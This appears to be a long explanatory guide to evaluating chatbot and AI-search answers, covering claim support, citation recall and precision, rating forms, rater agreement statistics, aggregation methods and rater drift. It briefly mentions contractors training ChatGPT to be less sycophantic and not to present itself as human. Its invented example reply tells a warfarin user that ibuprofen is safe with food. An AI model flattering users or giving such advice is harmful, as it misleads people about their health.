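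Two people checked the model's work. In 100 overviews, only 24 of the 1,379 extracted claims broke the rules, but the model had missed another 273 facts. The checkers also agreed with 98 of 100 labels. Clear is by far the most common label, but that sample contained only 20 Clear labels, one of them wrong, so the true error rate for this label could be anywhere from under 1% to about 25%.

The sample also limits the result. More than half of the searches were about sport, and only 74 of the overviews came from health searches. The 11% figure is therefore weak evidence about the answers that could do the most harm.

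A low failure rate per claim can mean a high failure rate per answer. The overviews contained about 13 claims each, of which an average of 1.4 lacked proper support. If these claims were spread at random, only about 22% of overviews (0.89^13) would have none. The real share is probably higher, because an overview with one such claim is likely to have others.

Scoring individual claims also doesn't catch omissions, such as the missing warning in the original ibuprofen reply. Raters can find omissions only by reading the whole answer with the person's need in mind.

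Some answers make sense only as part of a conversation. Google gives the example of someone who asks AI Mode to compare cats and dogs, then asks "Which one lives longer?" A rater who sees only the second question can't tell whether an answer about cats and dogs is right. Google warns that AI Mode may lose the context after several questions, or carry it over to a question the person meant to be separate. Raters need the earlier messages to notice either mistake.

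The simplest way to compare two versions of a chatbot in conversation is to cut off a stored conversation before one of the chatbot's replies and have each version write that reply. Both versions then respond to the same conversation, although an older version wrote the earlier replies. A person can instead talk to each version from the start. This tests whether the chatbot asks a useful question or recovers from a misunderstanding, but the two conversations soon diverge and become hard to compare. A team could use stored conversations for routine tests and a smaller number of full conversations before a major release.

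### Scoring answers alone or together

For AI Overviews, Google used both its rating programme and side-by-side comparisons before launch. It also had testers try to provoke bad answers.

Project Lily combines the two approaches in one task. According to Cox, a contractor reads a user's prompt, writes a summary of what they want, and then rates and critiques a set of replies. OpenAI wants replies that reflect the user's intent, give accurate help, and have a clear, natural and suitably warm style. The contractors also train ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and not to present itself as human.

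The summary helps the team as well as the contractor. Suppose a user pastes in a broken spreadsheet formula. One contractor thinks the user wants it fixed, and another thinks the user wants to know why it failed. They will probably prefer different replies, and the team can see why from their summaries. Without the summaries, the team might conclude that one contractor was careless.

Rating several replies together also saves reading time. If a contractor ranks four replies, the team gets six pairs in which one reply beat another (4 × 3 / 2). These aren't independent, though, because a contractor who misread the prompt may have got all six wrong. The written critiques give the reasons for a rating, which scores and rankings leave out. Two replies may both get 3 out of 5, one because it is rude and the other because it contains a false date, and the developers would have to fix these problems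 in different ways.

### Why usefulness and support need separate scores

Google assesses AI Overviews on several attributes, including factuality, length, format and clarity. An older experiment gives a good reason not to rely on a single overall score, although one would be quicker to collect.

In early 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 questions to Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat, which all answered with links to sources. NeevaAI declined to answer 23% of the questions. The researchers recruited 34 raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and trained them with individual feedback on five practice answers. They paid raters $1 for each answer with citations and $0.38 for each answer without, aiming for $15 an hour.

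Raters first saw the answer without its citations and scored it from 1 to 5 for fluency and for usefulness. They then set aside any sentence that made no claim about the world, such as a question to the user. Obvious claims, such as "The Pope is Catholic", still needed a source. Finally, raters opened the cited pages and judged whether each one supported its sentence fully, partly or not at all. If a sentence had several citations, they also judged whether the pages together supported it.

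Liu and colleagues turned these judgements into two measures. Citation recall is the share of sentences that have full support from their citations, among those that make a claim about the world. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their sentence:

precision = (*F* + *P*) / *N*

Here *N* is the number of citations, and *F* is the number that fully support their sentence. *P* is the number that partially support their sentence, counted only when the sentence's citations fully support it together but none does alone. Suppose an answer includes the sentence "Cycling improves heart health and lowers cholesterol" and cites one page for each benefit. Neither page supports the whole sentence, but together they do, so both count toward *P*. An engine would have high recall but very low precision if it cited the whole web after every sentence, and perfect precision but low recall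 if it gave a single correct citation in a long answer.

Recall averaged 51.5% and precision 74.5% across the four engines. Raters still gave the answers an average of 4.50 out of 5 for usefulness.

| Engine | Recall | Precision | Usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

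Liu and colleagues reported a correlation of −0.96 between usefulness and precision, and −0.53 between usefulness and recall. They suspected copying was the cause, because engines with high precision often copied sentences from their sources, which made the sentences easy to support but not always relevant. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat gave accurate citations for statements about biological evolution, while YouChat wrote a relevant answer with no citations.

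Each of these correlations rests on just four data points, since the averages in the table are enough to reproduce them. The correlation for recall depends entirely on YouChat, because among the other three engines, those with higher recall also had higher usefulness scores. The study therefore doesn't establish that people find well-sourced answers less useful. But it is strong evidence that usefulness scores can be high even when sourcing is bad, because the engine that raters found most useful supported only one sentence in nine.

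In 2026, Xu and colleagues found support for 89% of the claims in AI Overviews. The remaining 11% can't be compared directly with the 48.5% of statements that Liu and colleagues found unsupported in 2023, because the studies used different questions, products and scoring methods. Liu and colleagues failed a whole sentence if any part of it lacked support, while Xu and colleagues would fail only the unsupported part. The 2023 raters also considered only the citations attached to a sentence, whereas in 2026 a claim passed if any page cited in the overview supported it. Answers may well have improved a great deal, but someone would have to apply one method to both sets to measure the change.

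Good sources don't guarantee an accurate summary either. The websites that AI Overviews cited averaged 0.73 on a 0-to-1 credibility scale, compared with 0.61 for the ordinary results on the same page. But Xu and colleagues found little relationship between the quality of the sources and whether the claims matched them. Raters therefore still need to read the cited pages, even when those pages have a high Page Quality rating.

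### What raters may look up

Raters should read only the cited pages when judging whether they support a statement. They should check whether the statement is true against other reliable sources, as Google's raters do when they check a restaurant's phone number on its own website. If a task doesn't separate these questions, one rater may pass a true statement with a useless citation and another may fail it.

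Google's *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, published for website owners in November 2026, also covers checks on both the responses and their links. *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) describes how Google produces them. Google first gives the model snippets from the ranked search results, and the model may run related searches. The model writes a response from what it finds and cites pages that support it. Google then chooses which links to display, partly for variety and a clear layout. A snippet can leave out a qualification that appears further down the page, so raters should read the relevant part of the page itself. They should also judge whether the links that users can see support the response, even if the model drew on others.

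Raters don't have time to check every claim against every cited page. The overviews that Xu and colleagues collected cited a median of eight pages, so checking 13 claims this way would take about 100 comparisons. A rater with four minutes could check any claim that would be dangerous if false, plus two others chosen at random. The team should calculate its accuracy rate from the random claims only, since the high-risk claims aren't a fair sample.

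The form also needs a "could not check" option. Xu and colleagues could read only the visible part of pages behind a paywall, and they left out social media and YouTube, so some of the claims they labelled Omitted may have had support in material they didn't check. Raters should work from saved copies, because a page may change after the chatbot cites it. The rules should also cover whether raters may ask another chatbot, which might repeat the mistake they are looking for.

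### A rating form for one flawed answer

Suppose the woman with back pain does mention her warfarin at the start of the conversation and then asks whether ibuprofen would help. The chatbot replies with four sentences and cites two web pages, both invented for this example. Page A describes ibuprofen's uses and side effects. Page B explains how to take it and doesn't mention warfarin. The rater first goes through the reply sentence by sentence.

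| Sentence | Cited pages | True? | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen is a common painkiller for back pain. | A | Yes | Yes |
| It can irritate your stomach, so take it with food. | A, B | Yes | Yes, by both together |
| Warfarin slows the clotting of your blood. | None | Yes | No |
| If you take ibuprofen with food, it is safe with warfarin. | B | No | No |

Two of the four sentences have full support, so recall is 50%. Three of the four citations count, so precision is (1 + 2) / 4, or 75%. The rater then fills in the rest of the form for the whole answer.

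| Question | Rater's entry |
|---|---|
| What does the person want? | To know whether she can take ibuprofen for back pain while on warfarin |
| How well does the answer meet that need? | Fails to Meet |
| How many sentences are true? | 3 of 4 |
| How good is the tone, from 1 to 5? | 5: clear and friendly |
| What is the worst fault? | It tells her the combination is safe, when she should ask a doctor first |
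| Could someone come to harm by following it? | Yes, seriously |
| What did you look up? | Both cited pages and the NHS advice on ibuprofen with other medicines |

The team shouldn't average these entries, because the good tone and the three true sentences would partly cancel out the dangerous one. A "yes" to the question about harm should send the answer to a doctor or pharmacist, whatever its other scores. The citation scores can't replace that question, because if the developers added a suitable source for the third sentence, recall would rise to 75% and precision to 80%, but the advice would be just as dangerous.

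## Measuring and handling disagreement between raters

A second rater filling in the same form for the warfarin reply may give its tone a 3 instead of a 5, or rate the reply Slightly Meets because most of it is true. Before a team averages ratings, it should measure how often its raters disagree and find out why.

### Kappa and alpha

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of answers to which two raters give the same label. Raw agreement can be high by chance, since two raters who accept almost everything will agree on most answers even if they never read them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

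κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the raw agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement that would occur if each rater gave out the same number of each label at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two raters judge 100 answers:

| | Rater B accepts | Rater B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A accepts | 70 | 10 |
| Rater A rejects | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 answers, so *p*ₒ is 0.80. Each accepts 80% of the answers, so by chance they would both accept 64% (0.8 × 0.8) and both reject 4% (0.2 × 0.2), which makes *p*ₑ 0.68. Kappa is therefore 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38.

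Now suppose the sample contains more bad answers. Both raters accept 40, both reject 40, and they disagree on the other 20, with each rater accepting 10 that the other rejects. Raw agreement is still 80%, but kappa is 0.60. If kappa rises from one month to the next, a team should check whether the mix of answers has changed before concluding that its raters have become more consistent.

Cohen's kappa is for two raters, and in this form it treats every disagreement as equally serious. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters, even if some of them skipped some answers, and it can count a near miss as a smaller disagreement. The formula is

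α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

where *D*ₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same answer, and *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between ratings paired at random from the whole set. Suppose two raters score four answers from 1 to 5, and their pairs of scores are 5 and 4, 4 and 4, 2 and 1, and 1 and 2. They match on only one answer. If any difference counts as a complete disagreement, alpha is just 0.09. But the raters never differ by more than a point, and they agree about which two answers are good. If the team measures disagreement by the squared difference instead, *D*ₒ is 0.75 and *D*ₑ is 4.82, so alpha is 0.84. A third version uses only the order of the ratings, which suits a scale like Needs Met, where the steps may not be equally large. Anyone who reports alpha should therefore name the version.

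Both statistics become unreliable when one label is very rare. In *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2025), two people and a language model labelled five interviews and found no impolite responses. Raw agreement was 100%, but alpha was undefined because the formula divides zero by zero when raters use only one label. For a label that should also be rare, such as dangerous medical advice, a team can take the answers that at least one rater flagged and report how many of them both raters flagged.

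### How much raters agree in practice

Raters of search results usually reach a kappa between 0.2 and 0.6. Thomas and colleagues collected earlier figures: 0.24 to 0.52 for crowd workers, 0.58 for people who judged the same documents in a controlled lab, 0.52 between two groups of trained raters, and 0.41 for judgments of medical documents' relevance.

Agreement about language-model output varies more widely and depends largely on what the raters have to judge. In *SocialPersona* (2026), three raters scored 30 chatbot replies, and alpha was 0.79 for fluency, 0.71 for concreteness and 0.65 for how well the reply covered the user's interests. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports. Kappa, in a version for more than two raters, was 0.43 overall, 0.50 on law and regulation,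 and 0.35 on the arts.

Experts don't always agree with each other more than other people do. In *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP* (2025), five experts rated models' analyses of company reports, and most values of alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, were near zero.

Researchers often describe these scores in words, but their conventions differ. *SocialPersona* treats anything below 0.67 as tentative, while the research-report study calls 0.43 moderate. It is more useful to judge a score by how the team will use the ratings. A kappa of 0.4 is poor if a single rating decides whether an answer about warfarin is safe, but it may be good enough for an average over thousands of answers.

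Fiction provides an extreme example. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven readers compared 60 pairs of model-written stories. Any two readers chose the same story only 52% of the time, and alpha was about 0.04. Yet in two of the three match-ups between models, the 95% interval for the share of choices favouring the reasoning model lay entirely above 50%. Together, the readers' choices revealed a difference between the models, even though they were nearly useless for deciding which of two stories was better.

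### When disagreement leaves the ranking intact

Voorhees (1998) tested the same idea on search engines. She worked at NIST, the US standards agency, which runs a long series of search evaluations called TREC. For each of 48 topics, the person who wrote the topic judged which documents were relevant, and two other raters independently judged a sample of the same documents. According to slides from NIST, there were 14 raters in total.

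The raters often disagreed. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012), which reanalysed the data, reports the overlap between the topic's author and each of the other two raters. Overlap is the number of documents both considered relevant, divided by the number at least one did. The overlaps were 0.42 and 0.49, but these figures overstate agreement because the sample contained an unusually large share of relevant documents. For the full set, the reanalysis estimated overlaps of 0.30 and 0.35. Raw agreement in the full set was about 91% for the first pair, but only because most documents were plainly irrelevant.

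Voorhees then scored the competing systems many times, choosing one of the three raters for each topic, and checked how much the ranking changed. She used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other:

τ = 1 − 2 × (share of pairs of systems that swap places)

The average τ was 0.938, so only about 3% of pairs swapped order. With 33 systems, that is about 16 of 528 pairs.

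The ranking was stable because a comparison depends only on the difference between two systems. A strict rater lowers the scores of both, and this largely cancels out. Random errors count against one system on one topic and the other on the next, so averaging over topics reduces their effect. Stricter raters still lower the scores themselves, so a rule such as "release if the average is at least 80" could lead to a different decision even if the ranking stayed the same.

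Disagreements between raters also fail to cancel out when they are related to the difference between the systems. Suppose one version of a chatbot writes long answers, another writes short ones, and raters choose only by length. If 60% of the raters prefer long answers, the first version wins by 60 to 40. If 60% of a different group prefer short answers, it loses by the same margin. Collecting more ratings from either group would only give the team a more precise estimate of that group's preference.

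A small change in the judgements can also reverse the order of systems with similar scores. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, repeated Voorhees's experiment with 43 Bing queries and newer search systems. Eight researchers judged the results again on a four-grade scale, with two on each query. Kappa between the original rater and the new ones was only 0.11 to 0.19, or about 0.3 when the grades were reduced to relevant and irrelevant. The overall rankings of the systems were still similar, with a τ of 0.88 to 0.90.

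However, some individual systems changed rank considerably. One that used GPT-4o to reorder results from an older keyword search fell significantly under the new judgements. The best systems had also reached the limit of what the original labels could measure. They scored 0.78 to 0.80 against those labels, on a scale of ranking quality from 0 to 1. Parry and colleagues ranked the same documents by the new raters' average judgements, and that ranking scored 0.81. A system that scored higher than 0.81 might only have become better at predicting the original raters' opinions.

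Developers usually compare a new version of a chatbot with the previous one. The two are likely to be close in quality, and their responses often differ in length or tone, so developers can't rely on Voorhees's result. They could split their raters into random halves to see whether chance alone changes the winner, and then compare groups of raters with different backgrounds or tastes.

### Why raters disagree

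Many disagreements come from an unclear task. Parry and colleagues used the query "dog day afternoon meaning", which could refer to the phrase or to the film of that name. Kappa was 0.08 for another query, "is cdg airport in main paris". One rater accepted pages that only placed the airport near Paris, while the other rejected most pages that gave no travel details.

Giving raters an agreed description of what the user wanted should help, but may not be enough. Parry and colleagues tried fixed descriptions on only three queries, a very small test, and concluded that the ambiguity of the query mattered more than which description the raters had.

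Raters may also need a clearer rule for using the scale. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five raters compared 120 pairs of answers and agreed with an alpha of 0.47. In 63% of their disagreements, one rater called a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, their average kappa was 0.68. A team that sees this pattern should define what counts as a tie before replacing raters.

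Other disagreements are slips, in which a rater misreads the answer or forgets a rule, and might judge it differently on another day. According to the 2012 reanalysis of the TREC data, one study of a legal search task attributed most errors to clear failures to follow the instructions. But it examined only judgements that participants had appealed because they thought them clearly wrong. Another study found that more detailed instructions did not reduce errors. So adding detail won't necessarily prevent slips, though it may resolve real ambiguities.

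Raters may also lack the expertise to notice a problem. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected an unusually large number of safety ratings by having the same 123 Americans judge 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. They removed 19 raters who had worked suspiciously fast or given every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings for each conversation. A safety expert also labelled each conversation, and five others checked the label.

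The expert and the majority of the crowd disagreed on 34% of the conversations. In 30% only the expert saw a danger, and in 4% only the crowd did. The experts may have recognised harms that the crowd missed, but they also write the company's rating guidelines, so some of the gap may reflect company policy rather than better knowledge. A question about warfarin and ibuprofen has a factual medical answer, but an expert's label on whether a political joke is acceptable may be just one more opinion.

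### Differences of taste and values

Aroyo and colleagues recruited raters of different ages and ethnic groups to look for differences of this kind. Latine raters agreed with one another most on a chance-corrected measure, but white raters agreed most when measured by the share who gave the most popular response. These differences are a reason to check results by group. They don't establish that every gap between groups comes from values, because the researchers could not fully separate sincere differences of belief from carelessness or a badly designed task.

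In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, to rate the importance of various chatbot qualities from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness each averaged between 86 and 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. Participants disagreed more about whether a chatbot should reflect their own values. Some cared a great deal about this and others hardly at all, giving an average of 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

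The participants all spoke English and were disproportionately white, Western and educated, so the true range of opinion is probably wider. Their survey answers also corresponded only weakly to the reasons they gave for preferring particular replies. People who agree that facts are important may still disagree about which claims are true.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes in two large collections of paired answers, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They counted a pair as divergent if raters favoured different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By that standard, raters diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and assigned one or more causes to each. The most common included:

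| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace |
| Format | 20% | 32% | A numbered list or headings in a comparison of two hot pots |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one model describes itself and the other plays along |
| Taste | 14% | 22% | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" |
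| Errors | 14% | 24% | A wrong algorithm for a problem in number theory |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that individual preference explains most of the disagreement and mistakes much less. That is plausible for open-ended requests, but they inferred the causes from the answers rather than asking the raters. When three of the researchers classified the same examples independently, their kappa was just under 0.6.

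A team can get better evidence about why two raters disagree by showing them each other's reasons and letting them reconsider. If one says "I missed the second paragraph", the disagreement came from a slip. If both understand the answer in the same way and still disagree, they probably differ in taste or values. The raters should enter their revised ratings separately, so that a confident rater can't talk the other into agreeing.

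### What each remedy assumes

The cause matters because each of the usual remedies works only under certain conditions.

| Remedy | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | There is one right label, and raters are about equally reliable and make different mistakes |
| Dawid-Skene model | There is one right label, raters make different mistakes, and each rater's error rates stay the same from answer to answer |
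| Expert adjudication | The expert knows the right label, and the team knows which answers to send |
| Reporting the spread or group results | The raters resemble the users, and each group is large enough |

Majority vote works well for correcting occasional careless mistakes. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time. The vote doesn't help if the raters share a misconception.

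A majority vote also hides real disagreement. Suppose 40% of users would find a reply offensive. A panel of three raters drawn at random from all users would label it offensive about 35% of the time, so the label would depend largely on who was on the panel. A panel of 101 would almost always label it acceptable, which would make the label more stable but hide the objection of 40% of users. Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem in training, where reward models predicted a clear winner even for pairs on which raters had disagreed.

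The Dawid-Skene model gives more weight to reliable raters and can estimate their reliability without gold labels. It starts with initial labels, such as the majority vote for each item, and calculates how often each rater departs from them and in which direction. It then uses these error rates to estimate new labels, uses the new labels to update the error rates, and repeats until the results settle.

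For example, suppose two raters accept an answer and a third rejects it. The first two are right 60% of the time, the third is right 90% of the time, and half of all answers are bad. If this answer is bad, the probability of these three ratings is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.144. If it is good, the probability is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.036. The answer is therefore four times as likely to be bad as good, and the model labels it bad despite the majority vote. But if only 10% of all answers are bad, the chance that this one is bad falls to about 31%, and the model labels it good. A team that uses the model to look for rare dangers should therefore examine the probabilities as well as the final labels.

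*Mix and Match* (2018) tested majority vote and the Dawid-Skene model against NIST's own labels on two sets of crowd judgements. In the set where the workers varied more in reliability, the Dawid-Skene model matched NIST's labels 70% of the time and majority vote 65%. In the other set, the figures were 81% and 80%. The model is most useful when some raters are much better than others.

It can do harm when the disagreement is about values. If a minority of raters consistently object to jokes about their religion, the model will treat them as inaccurate and give them less weight, even though they are reporting their views accurately.

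Expert adjudication is the obvious choice for the ibuprofen question. The team should send a pharmacist the answers that split the raters, every answer on certain high-risk subjects, and a random sample of the unanimous ones. Sending only the split answers would save money but miss the dangerous ones that all the raters accepted.

For matters of taste or values, the team can report the spread of ratings. "60% found the tone friendly and 40% found it patronising" is more useful to a developer than an average of 3.2. Reporting results for separate groups takes more raters than people often expect. In DICES, 21 of the 104 raters were Asian. If 40% of them called a conversation unsafe, the 95% margin of error for that conversation would be about 21 percentage points either way.

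A single form may need several of these methods. For the warfarin reply, a pharmacist should decide whether the advice is safe, a majority vote could settle whether a cited page supports a sentence, and the team could report the full range of opinions on tone.

### How to spend 1,000 ratings

Each extra rating of an answer uses money that could have paid for a rating of another answer. The formula for dividing a budget between requests and repeated answers also applies here, with repeated ratings of one answer replacing repeated answers to one request. Suppose the variance between requests is 0.6, the variance between raters is 1.2, and the team can afford 1,000 ratings.

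| Plan | Variance from requests | Variance from raters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 requests, one rating each | 0.6 / 1,000 = 0.0006 | 1.2 / 1,000 = 0.0012 | 0.0018 |
| 200 requests, five ratings each | 0.6 / 200 = 0.0030 | 1.2 / 1,000 = 0.0012 | 0.0042 |

Raters contribute the same amount to both totals because both plans use 1,000 ratings. The second plan is worse because it covers fewer requests. To match the first plan's precision with five ratings per request, the team would need about 2,330 ratings. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reached the same conclusion by simulating studies with a fixed budget. Rating each document once gave more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many documents twice.

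The formula assumes that the ratings are independent, which they won't be if a few people give all of them. Suppose that 0.3 of the rater variance of 1.2 comes from some raters being consistently stricter than others. If ten raters score 100 requests each, their strictness adds 0.3 / 10, or 0.03, to the variance of the average score, and the total rises from 0.0018 to 0.0315. With 100 raters scoring ten requests each, the total would be 0.0045. For an absolute score, hiring more people may therefore help far more than adding requests. For a comparison, the same raters can score both systems, and most of the effect of their strictness cancels out.

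Some questions also require many ratings of the same item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) simulated evaluations with the DICES data. When the simulation accounted for how each rater behaved across conversations, the best number of raters per conversation rose from 40 to 100 for one measure of error. That measure depends on knowing what people think of each conversation, whereas the budget formula covers only the overall average.

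Even a team that wants only an average should have more than one person rate some of the requests. With one rating per request, it would see a total variance of 1.8 but couldn't tell how much came from the requests and how much from the raters. It also couldn't calculate kappa or alpha, notice that one rater often disagrees with the rest, or find requests that people interpret differently.

The team can run these checks within the same 1,000 ratings by having one person rate each of 850 requests and three people rate each of another 50. If it averages the three scores for each repeated request, the variance of the overall average rises only from 0.0018 to about 0.00195. It should choose the 50 at random, since agreement on a hand-picked set of difficult requests would be a poor guide to agreement on the rest. High-risk answers need a separate budget, because the team has to get each one right.

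## Detecting drift, carelessness and AI use among raters

Raters also disagree with their own earlier judgements. Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson (2011), in *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements*, measured how often this happened in TREC, the search evaluations that Voorhees studied. The TREC collections contain many near-identical documents, such as copies of a website or news stories that an agency sent out twice, and assessors often labelled both copies at different times. In pairs where the assessor had called at least one copy relevant, the two labels conflicted 15% to 19% of the time when the choice was between relevant and irrelevant, and up to 24% of the time when the scale also separated partially from highly relevant documents.

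Most of these conflicts were between adjacent grades. In the largest collection, 72% were between "not relevant" and "partially relevant", and only 7% were between the two ends of the scale.

Rater drift is a change in the standard raters apply, so it moves the average score, whereas changes that go equally often in both directions average out. A team can tell the difference by having raters score some old answers again. Suppose raters rescore 200 answers after three months and change 30 of the scores. If 15 went up and 15 went down, the raters are inconsistent, but there is no sign of drift. If 5 went up and 25 went down, a sign test gives z = 20 / √30, or about 3.7, so the raters have almost certainly become stricter.

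### How a standard moves without anyone changing it

Raters forget how they judged earlier items. In one of the web collections that Scholer and colleagues examined, assessors judged an average of 457 documents between two copies of a document that they labelled differently, compared with 207 between copies that they labelled the same. Labels were also more likely to match when the assessor had seen similar documents in between, which probably served as reminders. For one set of topics, another team asked assessors to run their own searches and judge the results, so similar documents came up close together. Labels conflicted for 8% of the pairs of copies in those judgements, compared with 16% in TREC's own. The numbers were small, but a team could easily do something similar by giving raters similar requests together.

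The items a rater has just seen also affect the next score, though researchers have found effects in opposite directions. In the largest TREC collection, assessors judged 20% of documents relevant overall, but 42% of those that came right after a relevant one. Relevant documents may have been next to each other in the list, so Scholer and colleagues also checked duplicate documents that had received different labels. The second copy's label still tended to match the label of the document judged just before it.

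In 2013, Scholer and different colleagues found a contrast effect, called threshold priming, over a longer run of documents. People who began with low-relevance documents gave later documents higher scores than people who began with better ones, according to *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024). That paper also reports a similar effect in most of its tests of language models as judges. Thomas and colleagues report that when people in the 2013 experiment saw a document again, they gave it the same label only 52% of the time. Both kinds of effect are reasons to shuffle the answers, so that one system's answers don't always follow good or bad ones. Starting each session with examples from the whole scale should also help.

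Threshold priming suggests that better chatbots could make raters stricter. After months of reading excellent answers, a rater may give a 3 to an answer they would once have given a 4. The 2013 experiment covered only a short run of documents, so it doesn't establish that expectations rise over months. Still, a team whose chatbot is improving quickly should check whether its raters are becoming stricter.

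The average score can also move when no individual rater changes. If a company replaces half its raters with people who score 0.4 points lower, the average falls by 0.2. New guidelines change the standard on purpose, but raters may apply them too widely, such as by becoming stricter about recipes after a new rule about missing medical warnings. The team can measure the full effect of new guidelines by randomly assigning raters to the old or new version and having both groups score the same answers.

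Such shifts could change which system wins a comparison. Scholer and colleagues ranked search systems twice, once using the relevant documents from the early half of each judging list and once using those from the late half. In the 2006 evaluation, Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.61, compared with 0.76 to 0.95 for random halves. But TREC had not shuffled the documents. In some years they were grouped by news source, and in others they were web pages listed in the order a program had collected them. The two halves therefore contained different kinds of documents, which may explain much of the gap.

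### How exam researchers look for drift

Exam boards have the same problem with essay markers. *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory* (Park, 2011) reviews several examples. In one large assessment, trained markers differed in severity on each of seven marking days. In another study, the severity of people rating dramatic performances changed significantly over a month, whether or not they were experts.

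Researchers often measure severity with a many-facet Rasch model, which separates the quality of an essay from the strictness of the marker:

ln(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = *q* − *s* − *t*ₖ

Here *P*ₖ is the probability of a score of *k*, *q* is the essay's quality, *s* is the marker's severity, and *t*ₖ is the difficulty of getting *k* rather than *k* − 1. If the right-hand side is 0.5 for a score of 4, a marker choosing between 3 and 4 has a 62% chance of giving a 4. If the marker's severity then rises by 0.5, the chance falls to 50%. Researchers can look for drift by estimating *s* separately for each day or week.

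Unless markers score some of the same essays, a low average could mean either a strict marker or weak essays. On the Advanced Placement English literature exam, which American pupils take for college credit, each essay normally got a single mark. Wolfe, Myford and colleagues (2007), in *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition*, therefore had a panel of experienced markers choose benchmark essays and agree on their scores. The researchers gave copies to the other markers during the exam's marking session and recorded when each marker started and finished every packet of essays.

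*Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time* (Myford and Wolfe, 2009) found that, in data from the 2002 exam, some markers' accuracy changed as marking went on, while others changed how they used particular scores. A team that tracks only average scores could miss the second kind of change, because a rater who stops giving 1s and 5s may keep the same average while no longer separating dangerous answers from mediocre ones.

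In Park's simulations, changes in markers' severity had little effect on how accurately a statistical model sorted essays into grades, but changes in their ability to tell good essays from bad had a larger effect. A model can estimate a marker's severity and allow for it, but it can't recover differences that the marker failed to notice. A team that averages raw scores doesn't correct for severity, so it should monitor both kinds of change.

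Statistical monitoring can miss drift. Wolfe, Moulder and Myford, in *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*, tested it on simulated ratings. It could identify raters who began to avoid or overuse the ends of the scale, but it detected practice or fatigue effects more than half the time only when they were very large. *A many-facet Rasch analysis of rater effects* compared two sessions of a spoken English test held a year apart and found that new raters were no less stable than experienced ones. Two raters' severity drifted more than the model predicted.

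### Controls within the rating queue

A team can mix most of its checks into the ordinary work, so that raters don't take special care over them.

| Control | What raters do | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden gold items | Score answers that already have a trusted label | Carelessness by raters who recognise the items |
| Repeated items | Score an answer they scored weeks earlier | Mistakes that a rater makes every time |
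| Anchor set | Score a frozen set of answers at regular intervals | Changes that affect only new kinds of answer |
| Overlap | Old and new raters score the same answers | Changes that both groups share |
| Old and new systems in one batch | Score both systems' answers in shuffled order, without knowing which is which | Drift between one batch and the next |

Gold items are best for finding individual raters who need attention. Suppose a careful rater gets 90% of gold items right, and the team reviews anyone who gets 14 or fewer out of 20. The team would review about 1% of careful raters because of bad luck. If a guess has a one-in-five chance of being right, a rater who guesses on half of the tasks would average 55%, and the team would catch them about 94% of the time. A rater who guesses on a fifth of the tasks would average 76%, and the team would catch them only about a third of the time.

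In a workforce of 1,000 careful raters, the same rule would still flag about 11. The team should therefore look at the flagged raters' other work before dismissing anyone, and check whether the gold labels are right. If the team confirms that a rater was guessing, it should discard all of that person's ratings from the affected period. Discarding only those that disagree with other raters would make the remaining ratings look more reliable than they are.

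Bing runs a similar check on the language model that labels its search results. Thomas and colleagues report that Bing has the model relabel a fixed set of queries and expects no change from day to day. Trained assessors also relabel a sample of the model's recent work every week, and specialists investigate any shift in how often the assessors and the model disagree.

### Correcting a score with an anchor set

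Suppose raters score a fresh sample of a chatbot's answers in January and another in June, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each time, they also score the same anchor set.

| | January | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh answers | 3.62 | 3.55 | −0.07 |
| Anchor set | 3.60 | 3.40 | −0.20 |

The chatbot appears to have become slightly worse. But the anchor answers haven't changed, so their lower score must come from the raters or from chance. If raters became stricter by the same amount on both sets, the team can subtract the anchor's change from the chatbot's:

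corrected change = −0.07 − (−0.20) = +0.13

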